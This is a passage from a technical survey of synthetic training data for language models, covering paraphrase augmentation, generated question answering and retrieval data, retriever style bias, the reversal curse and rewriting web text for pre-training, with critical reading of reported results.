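Most of the differences were not significant. When one method was significantly better, it was usually paraphrasing, and its lead was largest with 5 to 20 examples per label. RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier in about 80% of cases, benefited least from paraphrases, probably because it had learned more of the alternative wordings in pre-training.

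Cegin and colleagues also found that generating fifteen new texts for each of 100 examples per label cost about $5 with a language model and 30 cents with BERT. They conclude that paraphrases are worth the money only when there are few human examples. But $5 is little compared with the cost of human work, since it would buy only seven edited reviews at the $0.65 per text that Kaushik and colleagues paid.

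Inoshita looked for the same effect by shrinking GoEmotions-13. With 1,000 human examples in total, CIEGAD scored 0.200 and EmbSMOTE 0.184. With 500, the scores were 0.079 and 0.074. Inoshita interprets these results as a reversal in favour of generated text, but the scores varied by about 0.025 between seeds, so neither difference is significant. At 500 examples, the classifiers had taken fewer than 100 training steps and had hardly learned the task. Even this smallest set averaged 38 examples per class, which is above the range where Cegin and colleagues found the clearest gains.

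The published results for *LLM2LLM* come from very small training sets. On SST-2, 44 synthetic examples raised accuracy to 92.7%, while 40 additional human examples raised it to only 72.9%. On TREC, human examples did better, reaching 89.2% with 138 examples, compared with 78.8% for 135 synthetic ones. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 was 39.8 points, so ordinary fine-tuning reached only about 53%, close to chance. The benefit shrank with larger training sets, which is consistent with LLM2LLM's poor results in Inoshita's benchmark at 5,000 examples.

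*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* cut 12 data sets to 1,200 examples each. It trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to favour the paraphrase whose embedding was furthest from the original's. The model then paraphrased only the human examples that had been most informative in earlier training runs. This raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 10.5% in relative terms. Plain paraphrasing with AugGPT raised it by 5.6%, less than the 6.7% from EDA's random word edits.

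The gains varied widely between datasets. MNLI, ChemProt (interactions between chemicals and proteins) and a set of medical symptoms supplied about two-thirds of the total gain. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 42.8% to 59.8%, while on a set that separates subjective from objective sentences it rose from 95.75% to 95.80%. Accuracy on the three sets with the largest gains started between 43% and 74%, so most of the 10.5% gain cannot be noise near the ceiling of balanced two-class tasks, contrary to Inoshita's explanation.

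Human data for cyberbullying detection are scarce for ethical reasons, since annotators have to read the abuse. *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) used WhatsApp messages that school students wrote in role-play. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Grok 2 wrote similar conversations and then labelled each message as harmful or harmless. BERT trained on the 1,314 real messages had an accuracy of 80.9%, and adding synthetic ones raised this to 82.2% at best. This is about six more correct answers in a test set of 439, and it is the best result from 15 mixtures, so the gain may be due to chance.

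With a fifth of the real data, BERT scored 75.3%, and filling up the set with synthetic messages raised this to between 76.2% and 77.6%. With half of the real data, it scored 80.4% without synthetic messages and 79.8% with them, whichever of the three generators produced them. Since BERT did just as well when the other half was left out as when it was replaced, the 79.8% is weak evidence for Kazemi and colleagues' claim that synthetic data can replace half of the real messages.

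The balance of labels matters a lot when training on synthetic messages alone. Only 6.6% of GPT's messages were harmful, compared with about 30% of the real ones, and BERT trained on them scored about 69.7%, which is what a classifier would score by calling every message harmless. Training on Grok's messages, 65% of which were harmful, gave at most 52.7%, while training on Llama's, 17% of which were harmful, gave up to 75.5%. All three generators also wrote longer messages than the students did, averaging 8.2 to 13.7 words against 7.0, and used a narrower vocabulary.

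Labelled examples are scarce in many languages. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, January 2026) tested sentiment, topic and intent classification in 11 languages, including English, Welsh and Telugu, and sarcasm detection in English. Llama 3 70B received ten human examples and wrote 200 new texts for each label, then checked the texts and discarded those it judged unsuitable. The researchers trained smaller models on the remaining texts, without adding human examples.

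The smaller models fine-tuned on as few as 50 synthetic texts classified more accurately, on average across the tasks, than Llama 3 70B, which generated the texts. Fine-tuning on all the synthetic texts put them 13 points ahead in low-resource languages and 5 to 6 points ahead in English and German. Part of this lead may come from the ten human examples of how the data set assigns labels, which Llama 3 70B had when generating texts but not when classifying. On sentiment, which is common in pre-training data, the models fine-tuned on synthetic text never beat Llama 3 70B.

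Pecher and colleagues also compared synthetic texts with the same number of human ones. The two worked equally well up to about 100 examples, after which accuracy kept rising with human examples but levelled off with synthetic ones. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and 5 points in high-resource ones. Training on synthetic text also failed more often, with accuracy below chance, because the models overfitted it quickly. The generator was not instructed to vary its output, and the team suspects that the resulting lack of variety caused the plateau.

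### Why subjective labels are harder

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that classifiers trained on synthetic data did worse on tasks with more subjective labels. Within a single task, they also did worse on the examples that people found more subjective. The synthetic texts were less varied than human-written ones, especially on subjective tasks.

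A plausible reason for the link is that some labels depend more on annotators' judgement than others. Almost any question that begins with "Who" asks for a person, so a generator can easily write correct examples for that label. But the border between annoyance and disappointment depends on how individual annotators read each message. A generator asked for an annoyed message will tend to write an obviously annoyed one, so the classifier learns little about the border.

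Label subjectivity fits Inoshita's results better than class imbalance does. Emo and TREC both have six classes, and TREC is more imbalanced. Yet the best of the six language-model baselines trailed EmbSMOTE by 0.028 on Emo's emotions and by only 0.003 on TREC's question types. The comparison is suggestive at most, because TREC's scores are close to their ceiling, which leaves less room for a gap. An engineer with thousands of examples of a subjective, many-sided label has the least reason to use a generator of this size.

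### Tests on other sources

Nearly all of this evidence comes from in-distribution tests. Inoshita, Cegin and colleagues, Pecher and colleagues, Kazemi and colleagues and the 12-set study of diverse paraphrases all tested on held-out examples from the data sets that supplied their human texts. Cho and colleagues cite differences between hospitals as the motivation for their method, but they trained and tested their prediction models on notes from a single database.

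The original CIEGAD paper includes what it calls a robustness test, which enlarges the test set from 3,000 to 50,000 examples of the same data without introducing a different kind of input. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points without augmentation and by 0.3 points with it. Changes of this size are what random sampling would produce, since a sample of 3,000 has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

The exception is Lago and colleagues, who tested on Yelp but replaced the human film reviews with synthetic ones. Few studies have tested whether adding paraphrases or new examples to a human training set improves transfer.

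## Generating passages and questions for question answering and retrieval

A training example for question answering has a passage, a question and an answer, each of which must agree with the other two, whereas a film review for a sentiment classifier needs only one label that fits it. An LLM can turn any page of text into question-answering examples, but it can get any of the three parts wrong.

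### Writing a question and checking its answer

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used a procedure that later work has often copied:

1. Choose a passage. Alberti and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia, while some later systems have a generator write it.
2. Have one model pick a short string from the passage as the answer.
3. Have a second model write a question that this string answers.
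4. Give a third model the passage and the question without the answer, and keep the example only if it recovers the same string.

In their example, the passage says that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model picks "1903", the second asks when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third answers "1903". The two answers match, so the example stays. This round-trip check, Step 4, compares two models' answers, so it can miss errors made at any step. The table shows this for the invented festival review.

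| Step | Typical failure | Example | Why the check may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | The generator invents a fact | "The film won first prize" | The checker reads the same false passage |
| Answer | The passage does not support it | "Who wrote the script?", answered with "the two leads" | The checker may make the same guess |
| Question | It copies the passage's wording | "Which two people are superb and kept the reviewer watching to the end?" | Copied words make the answer easier to find |
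| Check | The surviving questions are all easy | Only simple "who" and "where" questions remain | The check itself removes questions that the checker finds hard |

Alberti and colleagues started from 8 million stretches of text. The check kept 2.4 million examples from models trained on SQuAD2, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and 3.2 million from models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. In a sample they read by hand, 39% of the 46 kept examples and 16% of the 44 discarded ones were correct. If those percentages held for the whole corpus, the check raised the proportion of correct examples from about a quarter to 39%, but discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct ones.

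Training BERT-Large on 4 million synthetic examples, some with wrong answers, and then on human-written questions raised its exact-match score on SQuAD2 from 78.7% to 81.2%. Filtered examples worked better than unfiltered ones. The later training on human-written questions probably corrected some of what the model had learned from the wrong answers.

The choice of model used to check generated questions also matters. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a different, preferably stronger model than the one to be trained. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the questions and then answered them again, which catches inconsistent answers but not mistakes that GPT-4 makes every time.

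Some recent pipelines specify a persona and a difficulty level in the prompt to vary question difficulty, according to *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). A round-trip check can still remove the hard questions afterwards.

### Questions meant to fool a model

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues set out to generate hard questions. They fine-tuned BART, a 2019 text generator from Facebook, on 10,000 SQuAD questions and on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people had written to fool the models BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. When they checked 30 outputs by hand, 93% were valid. Without the SQuAD questions, 77% were valid, and the more complex questions often did not match their answers.

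Checking questions with a single question-answering model would discard many hard ones because the model answered them incorrectly. Bartolo and colleagues therefore used six models. They kept an example if at least five gave the intended answer. If fewer did, but at least two agreed on an answer, that answer became the new label. They discarded the rest.

The next table shows F1 for RoBERTa-large after training on each version of the synthetic data alone, with human data for comparison.

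| Training data | Examples | SQuAD | Written to fool BERT | Written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 566,730 | 82.6 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| Synthetic, all six models recover the answer | 250,188 | 86.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 |
| Synthetic, kept or relabelled by vote | 528,694 | 87.0 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| The same, without low-confidence answer choices | 380,785 | 87.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
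| Human, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 117,599 | 86.9 | 65.3 | 54.2 |

Training on synthetic questions matched training on human ones on SQuAD, but scored 6.6 and 8.3 points lower on adversarial questions written to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Training on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on the human data worked best, raising F1 from 64.8 to 68.3 on the BERT set and from 53.1 to 58.0 on the RoBERTa set.

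Bartolo and colleagues then paid crowd workers to ask questions that the model would get wrong, and assigned each worker to a model at random. Workers fooled the model trained only on human data 17.6% of the time. Adding synthetic data to the training set lowered this rate to 8.8%, but adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions, on other Wikipedia passages, raised it to 12.3%.

Synthetic data also improved scores on nine of twelve question-answering sets, most of them from sources other than SQuAD. The largest gain was on SearchQA, where F1 rose from 25.5 to 34.3. Bartolo and colleagues describe the drops on the other three as insignificant, but F1 on TriviaQA fell from 70.8 to 65.5 with the larger synthetic set.

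### Passages from a generator

Bartolo and colleagues used only Wikipedia passages. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023), in *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, generated the passages as well as the questions. They gave GPT-3.5 a question from SQuAD and asked for a paragraph that answered it. T5, a smaller model, then wrote new question–answer pairs for each paragraph, which they filtered with a round-trip check. They trained RoBERTa-base on this data and tested it on newer Wikipedia questions, New York Times articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The table gives the F1 scores.

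| Training data | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Generated passages and questions | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| SQuAD + generated questions on real Wikipedia passages | 93.4 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| SQuAD + generated passages and questions | 92.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 81.7 |

In the third row, more questions on the same kind of passage appear to improve in-distribution scores and harm transfer. The New York Times figure is probably a misprint, because exact match on that test rose by 2 points while F1 reportedly fell by 7. The losses on Amazon and Reddit do not have this inconsistency. In a separate test, new questions on existing passages also lowered F1, by 0.7 points on New York Times articles and 2.5 on Amazon reviews.

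Generated passages did better, but the title's claim of improved robustness is too strong. The average gain was 1.6 points on the four shifted tests and 2.3 on SQuAD itself, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources grew slightly. Training ran for three epochs on each set, which also gave the larger set about twice as many training steps. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha also varied the amount of generated data, but did not hold the total fixed.

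### Matches and near misses in retrieval

Question-answering systems now often search for the passage themselves, and much of the work of 2025 and 2026 on synthetic questions concerns that search. A dense retriever is a model that converts questions and passages into embeddings and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. Each training example holds a question, a matching passage and one or more wrong ones. The usual loss is

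L = −log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))],

where s⁺ is the scaled similarity between the question and its match, and each s⁻ is the same for a wrong passage. Suppose the scale is 20 and the match has a similarity of 0.8. An unrelated passage with a similarity of 0.1 gives a loss below 0.000001, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A near miss with a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.018. Engineers therefore look for near misses, also known as hard negatives.

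Researchers usually score retrievers by nDCG@10. If only one passage is relevant and it appears at rank r in the first ten results, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), so rank 1 gives 1 and rank 3 gives 0.5. The scores below use a scale from 0 to 100.

Copied wording matters more in retrieval than in question answering, because a retriever can succeed by matching words. *FormBench* (2026) measured the effect on 1,500 generated test questions about patents. GPT-4o rewrote the questions until the share of their vocabulary that appeared in the source passage, weighted towards rare words, fell from 0.69 to 0.26. The score of BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell from 37.7 to 8.5. Nobody had yet checked whether the rewrites kept their meaning, so some may have lost information that the search needed. But generated questions do not always copy this much. On three of four tasks in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026),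 the synthetic training questions shared about as many words with their sources as the benchmark's official questions did.

Generated questions are also often similar to one another. In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found that using a few human examples to prompt for several questions about one passage produced near-paraphrases. They instead asked GPT-4o-mini for different types of question, such as causal, conditional and comparison questions. They trained the retriever Contriever on 80,000 passages from MS MARCO, Microsoft's large collection of search queries.

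| Training questions | MS MARCO passages | 14 other data sets | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human question per passage | 57.5 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| One generated question | 52.9 | 41.4 | 52.8 |
| Three varied generated questions | 53.3 | 40.8 | 55.2 |

Training on generated questions gave worse results than training on human ones on familiar data but better results on unfamiliar data, clearly so for multi-hop questions, which need evidence from several passages. To separate variety from quantity, Feng and colleagues compared training on five varied questions with training on five paraphrases of one question for each of 8,000 passages. Variety raised the score on NovelHopQA, a set of questions about novels, from 52.3 to 62.1, but lowered it on 2WikiMultihopQA from 66.3 to 63.2. They argue that variety helps more when the test questions are longer, citing correlations above 0.95,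 but these cover only four types of benchmark, which differ in much besides question length.

Human questions are not always better training data than synthetic ones. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) compared MS MARCO's human questions with questions written by Llama 3.1 8B and found neither clearly better. An earlier version, *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025), reports that a quality filter kept only 56,000 of 200,000 human questions, compared with 96,000 to 98,000 synthetic ones. The human questions may have been vaguer, or the filter may have favoured questions written with the passage in view. For narrow fields, however, *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a 2025 argument against using synthetic data unless human data are very limited.

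### Near misses that are too near

Some of the near misses used to train retrievers are actually correct matches. MS MARCO's annotators marked a few relevant passages per question, and engineers treat similar unmarked passages as wrong. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o to recheck these passages, and found at least one real match among the supposed near misses for more than half of the MS MARCO questions. They then trained the retriever E5 on original and repaired versions of a collection of seven data sets, and tested it on seven others that it had not seen in training. E5 scored 42.5 with the original data, 42.3 when they discarded every affected example, 43.1 when they removed only the false near misses, and 44.5 when they relabelled those passages as matches.

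Near misses written by a generator are more likely to have the same problem. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) trained DistilBERT on 10,000 MS MARCO queries and tested it on ten data sets. Its average score was 35.9 with near misses that BM25 found in the corpus, 36.6 with those that a neural model found, and 29.2 with a pool written by four language models. The generated passages had almost the same embeddings as the true matches, so some of them may have answered the question. Sinha also concludes that a larger generator is not reliably better, but the evidence is unreliable because seven of the ten scores for the best generator, Phi-4, are identical to those for Phi-4 combined with BM25, which suggests a copying error.

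An alternative is to start from the retriever's own mistakes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, did this in August 2026 for searches between photographs and captions, not text passages. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the current retriever and collect high-ranked wrong results.
2. Have a language model remove cases in which the "wrong" result is actually acceptable or the original pair is faulty.
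3. Edit only the detail that makes the result wrong. If a photograph shows people watching a projector and the retrieved caption mentions a skateboard, the editor changes "skateboard" to "projector".
4. Train on the edited version as a match and the unedited one as a near miss.

The edits are minimal, like counterfactual edits for classifiers, but they turn a wrong item into a right one. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) does the opposite, altering the key part of a matching document so that it narrowly fails to match.

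On 30,000 images from the COCO collection, RePair raised the share of correct first results from 60.5% to 62.6% when searching for captions, and from 44.2% to 46.1% when searching for images. Edited captions alone gave 62.1% and 45.7%, and edited images alone gave 61.8% and 45.9%, so either kind of edit achieved most of the gain. When Liu and colleagues started from ordinary examples instead of the retriever's mistakes, the results were no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Using the mistakes as near misses without editing them gave 60.8% and 44.2%.

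These were in-distribution tests. On a separate benchmark of attributes, relations and word order, RePair beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four measures, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Text passages would be harder, because a caption may be wrong in one detail, while a wrongly retrieved paragraph may need several changes.

### Where synthetic data help text embedders

Text embeddings are used for classification, clustering and judging similarity as well as search, so synthetic training data should help across many tasks. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) tested this by recreating the unreleased training data of Mistral-E5, a 2024 embedder. Llama 3.1 invented tasks, then wrote about 500,000 examples, each with an instruction, a query, a matching text and usually a similar text that does not match. The team added these to 1.5 million public examples and tested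 the resulting models on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 data sets.

The average score rose from 65.4 to 66.9 for Mistral 7B (version 0.2) and from 58.3 to 63.3 for the smaller Qwen2 1.5B. Data from the 8-billion-parameter Llama worked almost as well as data from the 70-billion-parameter one. On retrieval alone, Qwen2 rose from 48.2 to 54.4, but Mistral fell slightly from 58.7 to 58.2.

To find which types of synthetic data produced the gains, the researchers trained a model on each of the 16 possible combinations of four types, defined by the lengths of the query and the match. The influence of a type is the average score of the eight models trained with it minus the average of the eight trained without it. For Mistral, long queries with short matches, which resemble classification, added 6.65 points on classification and 1.19 on clustering. Short queries with long matches, which resemble search,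 added 0.27 on reranking (reordering search results) but lowered sentence similarity by 1.34. Short queries with short matches had no significant benefit in any category.

Even the clustering gain came mainly from two of eleven data sets, both of which group long texts by topic. The other nine may also have benefited, but a t-test with eight models on each side has little power to detect a gain, and the other three types of data varied within both groups, which added noise. The evidence for the trade-offs is stronger, and it suggests that synthetic examples improve an embedder more on tasks that resemble them than in general.

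### Sensitivity to the style of a passage

Training on synthetic passages can also teach a retriever to prefer their style. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, put human passages and Llama 2 rewrites of them in one collection and measured which version each retriever ranked higher. They subtracted the nDCG score for the rewrites from the score for the human passages and divided by the average of the two, so a positive percentage means a preference for human text.

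Before fine-tuning, Contriever scored +17.7% on passages for Natural Questions. Positive scores mean a preference for human text, and negative scores a preference for machine text. Fine-tuning on the human passages raised the score to +96.4%, while fine-tuning on the Llama 2 rewrites lowered it to −49.7%. Across four retrievers and two data sets, retrievers trained on rewrites preferred machine text in seven of eight cases. The test passages came from the same generator as the training passages, so the retrievers may have learned to prefer Llama 2's style rather than machine text in general. Training on human text can also lead to a preference for machine text, since fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved Contriever to −22.6%.

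The model that reads the retrieved passage is also sensitive to the passage's form. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (March 2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,000 questions and changed their style, source wording, sentence order, format or metadata. Llama 3.1 70B did the rewriting. A language model checked that the original and changed passages implied each other, and a text search checked that the correct answer was still there. The next table shows the effect on Mistral 7B for passages that contained the answer and questions that the model could also answer without a passage.

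| Change to the passage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler style | 7.3% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3.1 70B | 5.9% | 6.5% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Sentences in reverse order | 5.4% | 5.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Plain text converted to HTML | 9.3% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 65.2% |

Simplifying the style changed whether the answer was correct in 15% of cases but left average accuracy almost the same. *Brittlebench* found the same instability for reworded questions. Only changing the format clearly lowered average accuracy.

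Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 30,000 examples built from passages whose rewrites had changed an answer. Each question appeared with both the original and the rewritten passage. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer correctly with both, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one. The table shows how often a rewrite left the answer's correctness unchanged, for different questions and passages from a web search.

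| Type of change | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Source wording | 93.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Sentence order | 93.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Format | 90.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Metadata | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Training helped, and DPO transferred better than supervised fine-tuning for style and source wording. The gains were far larger on Wikipedia passages, where consistency under style changes rose from 10% to 96.5%, but Yang and colleagues had chosen those test cases because models failed on them. They also report only consistency after training, not accuracy, which does not show whether the answers became more correct.

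## Rewriting whole documents for fine-tuning and pre-training

Most synthetic documents have no label apart from the next token, so their wording affects which facts a model learns and which questions it can later use them to answer. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning models on facts that were not in their earlier training data.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is a model's failure to use a learned fact in the opposite direction. It arises because the training loss only trains the model to predict later text from earlier text. If a training document reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", training raises the probability of the film's title given the director's name, but not the probability of the name given the title.

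Lampinen and colleagues tested this with the data from *The Reversal Curse*, 3,600 short examples about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. For another, some examples put the name first and others the description. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on all the examples, then gave it descriptions from the name-first group and had it choose among four names.

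Accuracy was close to zero, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Whatever the description, the model preferred names it had seen at the end of a training example, all of which belonged to the other group. When the researchers instead put all the training documents into the prompt, without any fine-tuning, the model chose correctly almost every time. The model could therefore draw the conclusion while reading the documents, but fine-tuning stored the facts in a form it could use for only one kind of question.

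The remedy was to have a language model draw the conclusions before training and to add them to the training set. Lampinen and colleagues used two main prompts:

- The local prompt shows the generator one sentence and asks for restatements and inferences. From "trillips are taller than zax", it should write "zax are shorter than trillips".
- The global prompt shows it the whole training set and asks what follows from one document in combination with the others. If one document states that all glon are yomp and another that all troff are glon, it can write that all troff are yomp.

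On the celebrity data, fine-tuning with these additions was about as accurate as putting the documents in the prompt. The researchers also built a richer set of 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 categories, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. On these articles, augmented fine-tuning beat plain fine-tuning on rephrased facts, reversals and conclusions drawn from several facts, and it often beat putting the documents in the prompt. Every method did poorly on categories with only one fact in the training data.

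Plain fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this richer set, probably because other statements supported the same conclusion. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" can also use "eagles have wings" to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". The reversal curse is therefore worst for isolated facts.

The local prompt asks for reversals and the test consists of reversals, so many of the correct answers were probably in the augmented training set, almost word for word. The gains therefore show that a generator can work out these answers and that the trained model can remember them, but not that the trained model learned to reverse facts by itself. Remembering generated answers may be enough for a fixed body of knowledge, but the conclusions must be generated in advance, and 100 facts already form 4,950 pairs that might yield one.

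Generated text helped less when the model had to learn a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ, and fine-tuned a model on eight examples. Adding a note before each answer to name the type of expression improved the results when a program wrote the notes, but not when a language model did. The team had not tuned the prompt for generating these notes and describes the experiment as preliminary.

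### One sentence or one document at a time

The researchers also compared the prompts on the encyclopedia-style articles, adding a third that shows the generator a single document without the rest of the training set. All three improved on plain fine-tuning. The global prompt was generally the best, though the differences were small.

How the researchers split the documents for training also mattered. Independent splitting turns a ten-sentence article into ten training examples of one sentence each. Cumulative splitting also makes ten examples, but each contains a sentence and all those before it. Splitting consistently helped when the articles included generated inferences, and it sometimes hurt when they did not. One figure caption in the paper has this reversed, probably by mistake, since the researchers left their plain baseline unsplit for this reason.

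Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a restatement teaches little when it directly follows the original. Suppose an article contains "gruds are a type of abmes" and then "abmes include gruds". After reading the first sentence, the model might give the last word of the second a probability p of 0.9. The gradient on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 here. If the second sentence were a separate example, p might be 0.01, and 1 − p would be 0.99, about ten times as large. Engineers who add restatements to a document should therefore probably train on them as separate examples.

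### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on a new fact can also lead a model to apply it in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested this with 1,320 short texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, each built around one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "ramen". They inserted one text at a time into ordinary fine-tuning, as one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive batches. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

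Priming occurs when training on a text makes its keyword more likely in answers to unrelated prompts. The priming score is the average of P_after(w | T) / P_before(w | T), where w is the keyword and T ranges over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand is". If the probability of "vermilion" after one such prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, that prompt contributes a ratio of 200. The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was to the model before training. Priming occurred when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 0.001 in the training text, and hardly at all otherwise.

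This suggested that a rewrite could reduce the leak by making the keyword less surprising. One text described ripe bananas as vermilion. Gemini's rewrite first describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color", which makes "vermilion" a natural next word. With invented numbers, the keyword might have a probability of 0.00001 in the original, which gives a loss of 11.5. In the rewrite, "red-orange" might have a probability of 0.01 and "vermilion" 0.05, which spreads the surprise over two smaller losses of 4.6 and 3.0.

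These "stepping-stone" rewrites reduced the priming score of the texts that had leaked most by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original statement. Rewording a text and shuffling its sentences reduced priming less, as did rewriting it to describe the consequences of the claim.

Some of the 75% may be a selection effect, since texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower on any second attempt. Selection would not explain why stepping stones did better than the other rewrites. The rewrites may also work in more than one way. The one about bananas mentions "its typical yellow hue", which restates the true colour as well as preparing the model for the false one.

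Changing the training procedure worked better than changing the text. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the parameter updates, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%, and the model still remembered most of the new text.

### Four ways to write pre-training text

Engineers rewrite documents for pre-training mainly because good web text is scarce. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, contains about 1 trillion unique tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion. Repeating the same pages helps less after about four passes.

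A generator can produce more text in four main ways. The table illustrates them using an invented web page about a festival that showed 40 films in five days.

| Method | What the generator writes | Source of the facts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same page in encyclopedic English | The page | Lost or altered details |
| Question formats | "How many films did the festival show per day on average?", with the solution 40 ÷ 5 = 8 | The page | Repetitive templates |
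| Continuation | Further paragraphs about the festival | The page and the generator | Invented details |
| Textbook from scratch | A chapter on how festivals choose films, from a keyword or outline | The generator | The generator's errors and narrow range |

Su and colleagues used the first two methods at scale to build Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 4.4 trillion real tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones. They used Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise. The model also made five further versions of the best pages, including question–answer pairs and lists of facts. They first cut documents into short segments because the model oversimplified long ones.

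In models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, rewriting the worst pages raised average accuracy over ten benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0%. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the best pages with synthetic versions raised it from 55.8% to 56.7%. In Inoshita's classification benchmark, repeating real examples worked as well as generated text or better, but here new versions of a page improved accuracy slightly more than further repeats did.

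However, rewriting the worst pages lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewrites introduced false information, but they did not check them against the originals. The suspicion is reasonable, because a small generator dropped half of the medical keywords in the hospital notes of Cho and colleagues.

### Fourteen kinds of training data compared

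*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, April 2026) compares 12 rewriting prompts under the same conditions. For each prompt, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote pages from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The team then trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half from FineWeb-HQ itself. Each model's score is its average over 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense, mathematics and tables, on a scale from 0 to 100.

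| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ + passages of extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.82 |
| FineWeb-HQ + summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ + lists of facts | 13.11 |
| FineWeb-HQ + Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| FineWeb-HQ + condensed versions | 13.17 |
| FineWeb-HQ + rewrites planned by an "expert" persona | 13.72 |
| FineWeb-HQ + continuations | 13.73 |
| DCLM alone | 13.77 |
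| FineWeb-HQ + tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ + lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ + varied question–answer pairs | 14.58 |
| FineWeb-HQ + tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ + maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-style paraphrase scored 1.32 points above its source corpus, so plain rephrasing improved the text they started with. The paraphrase scored 0.63 points below DCLM, the baseline they use to conclude that most established rewriting prompts add little to good web text. But none of the synthetic text in the table came from DCLM.

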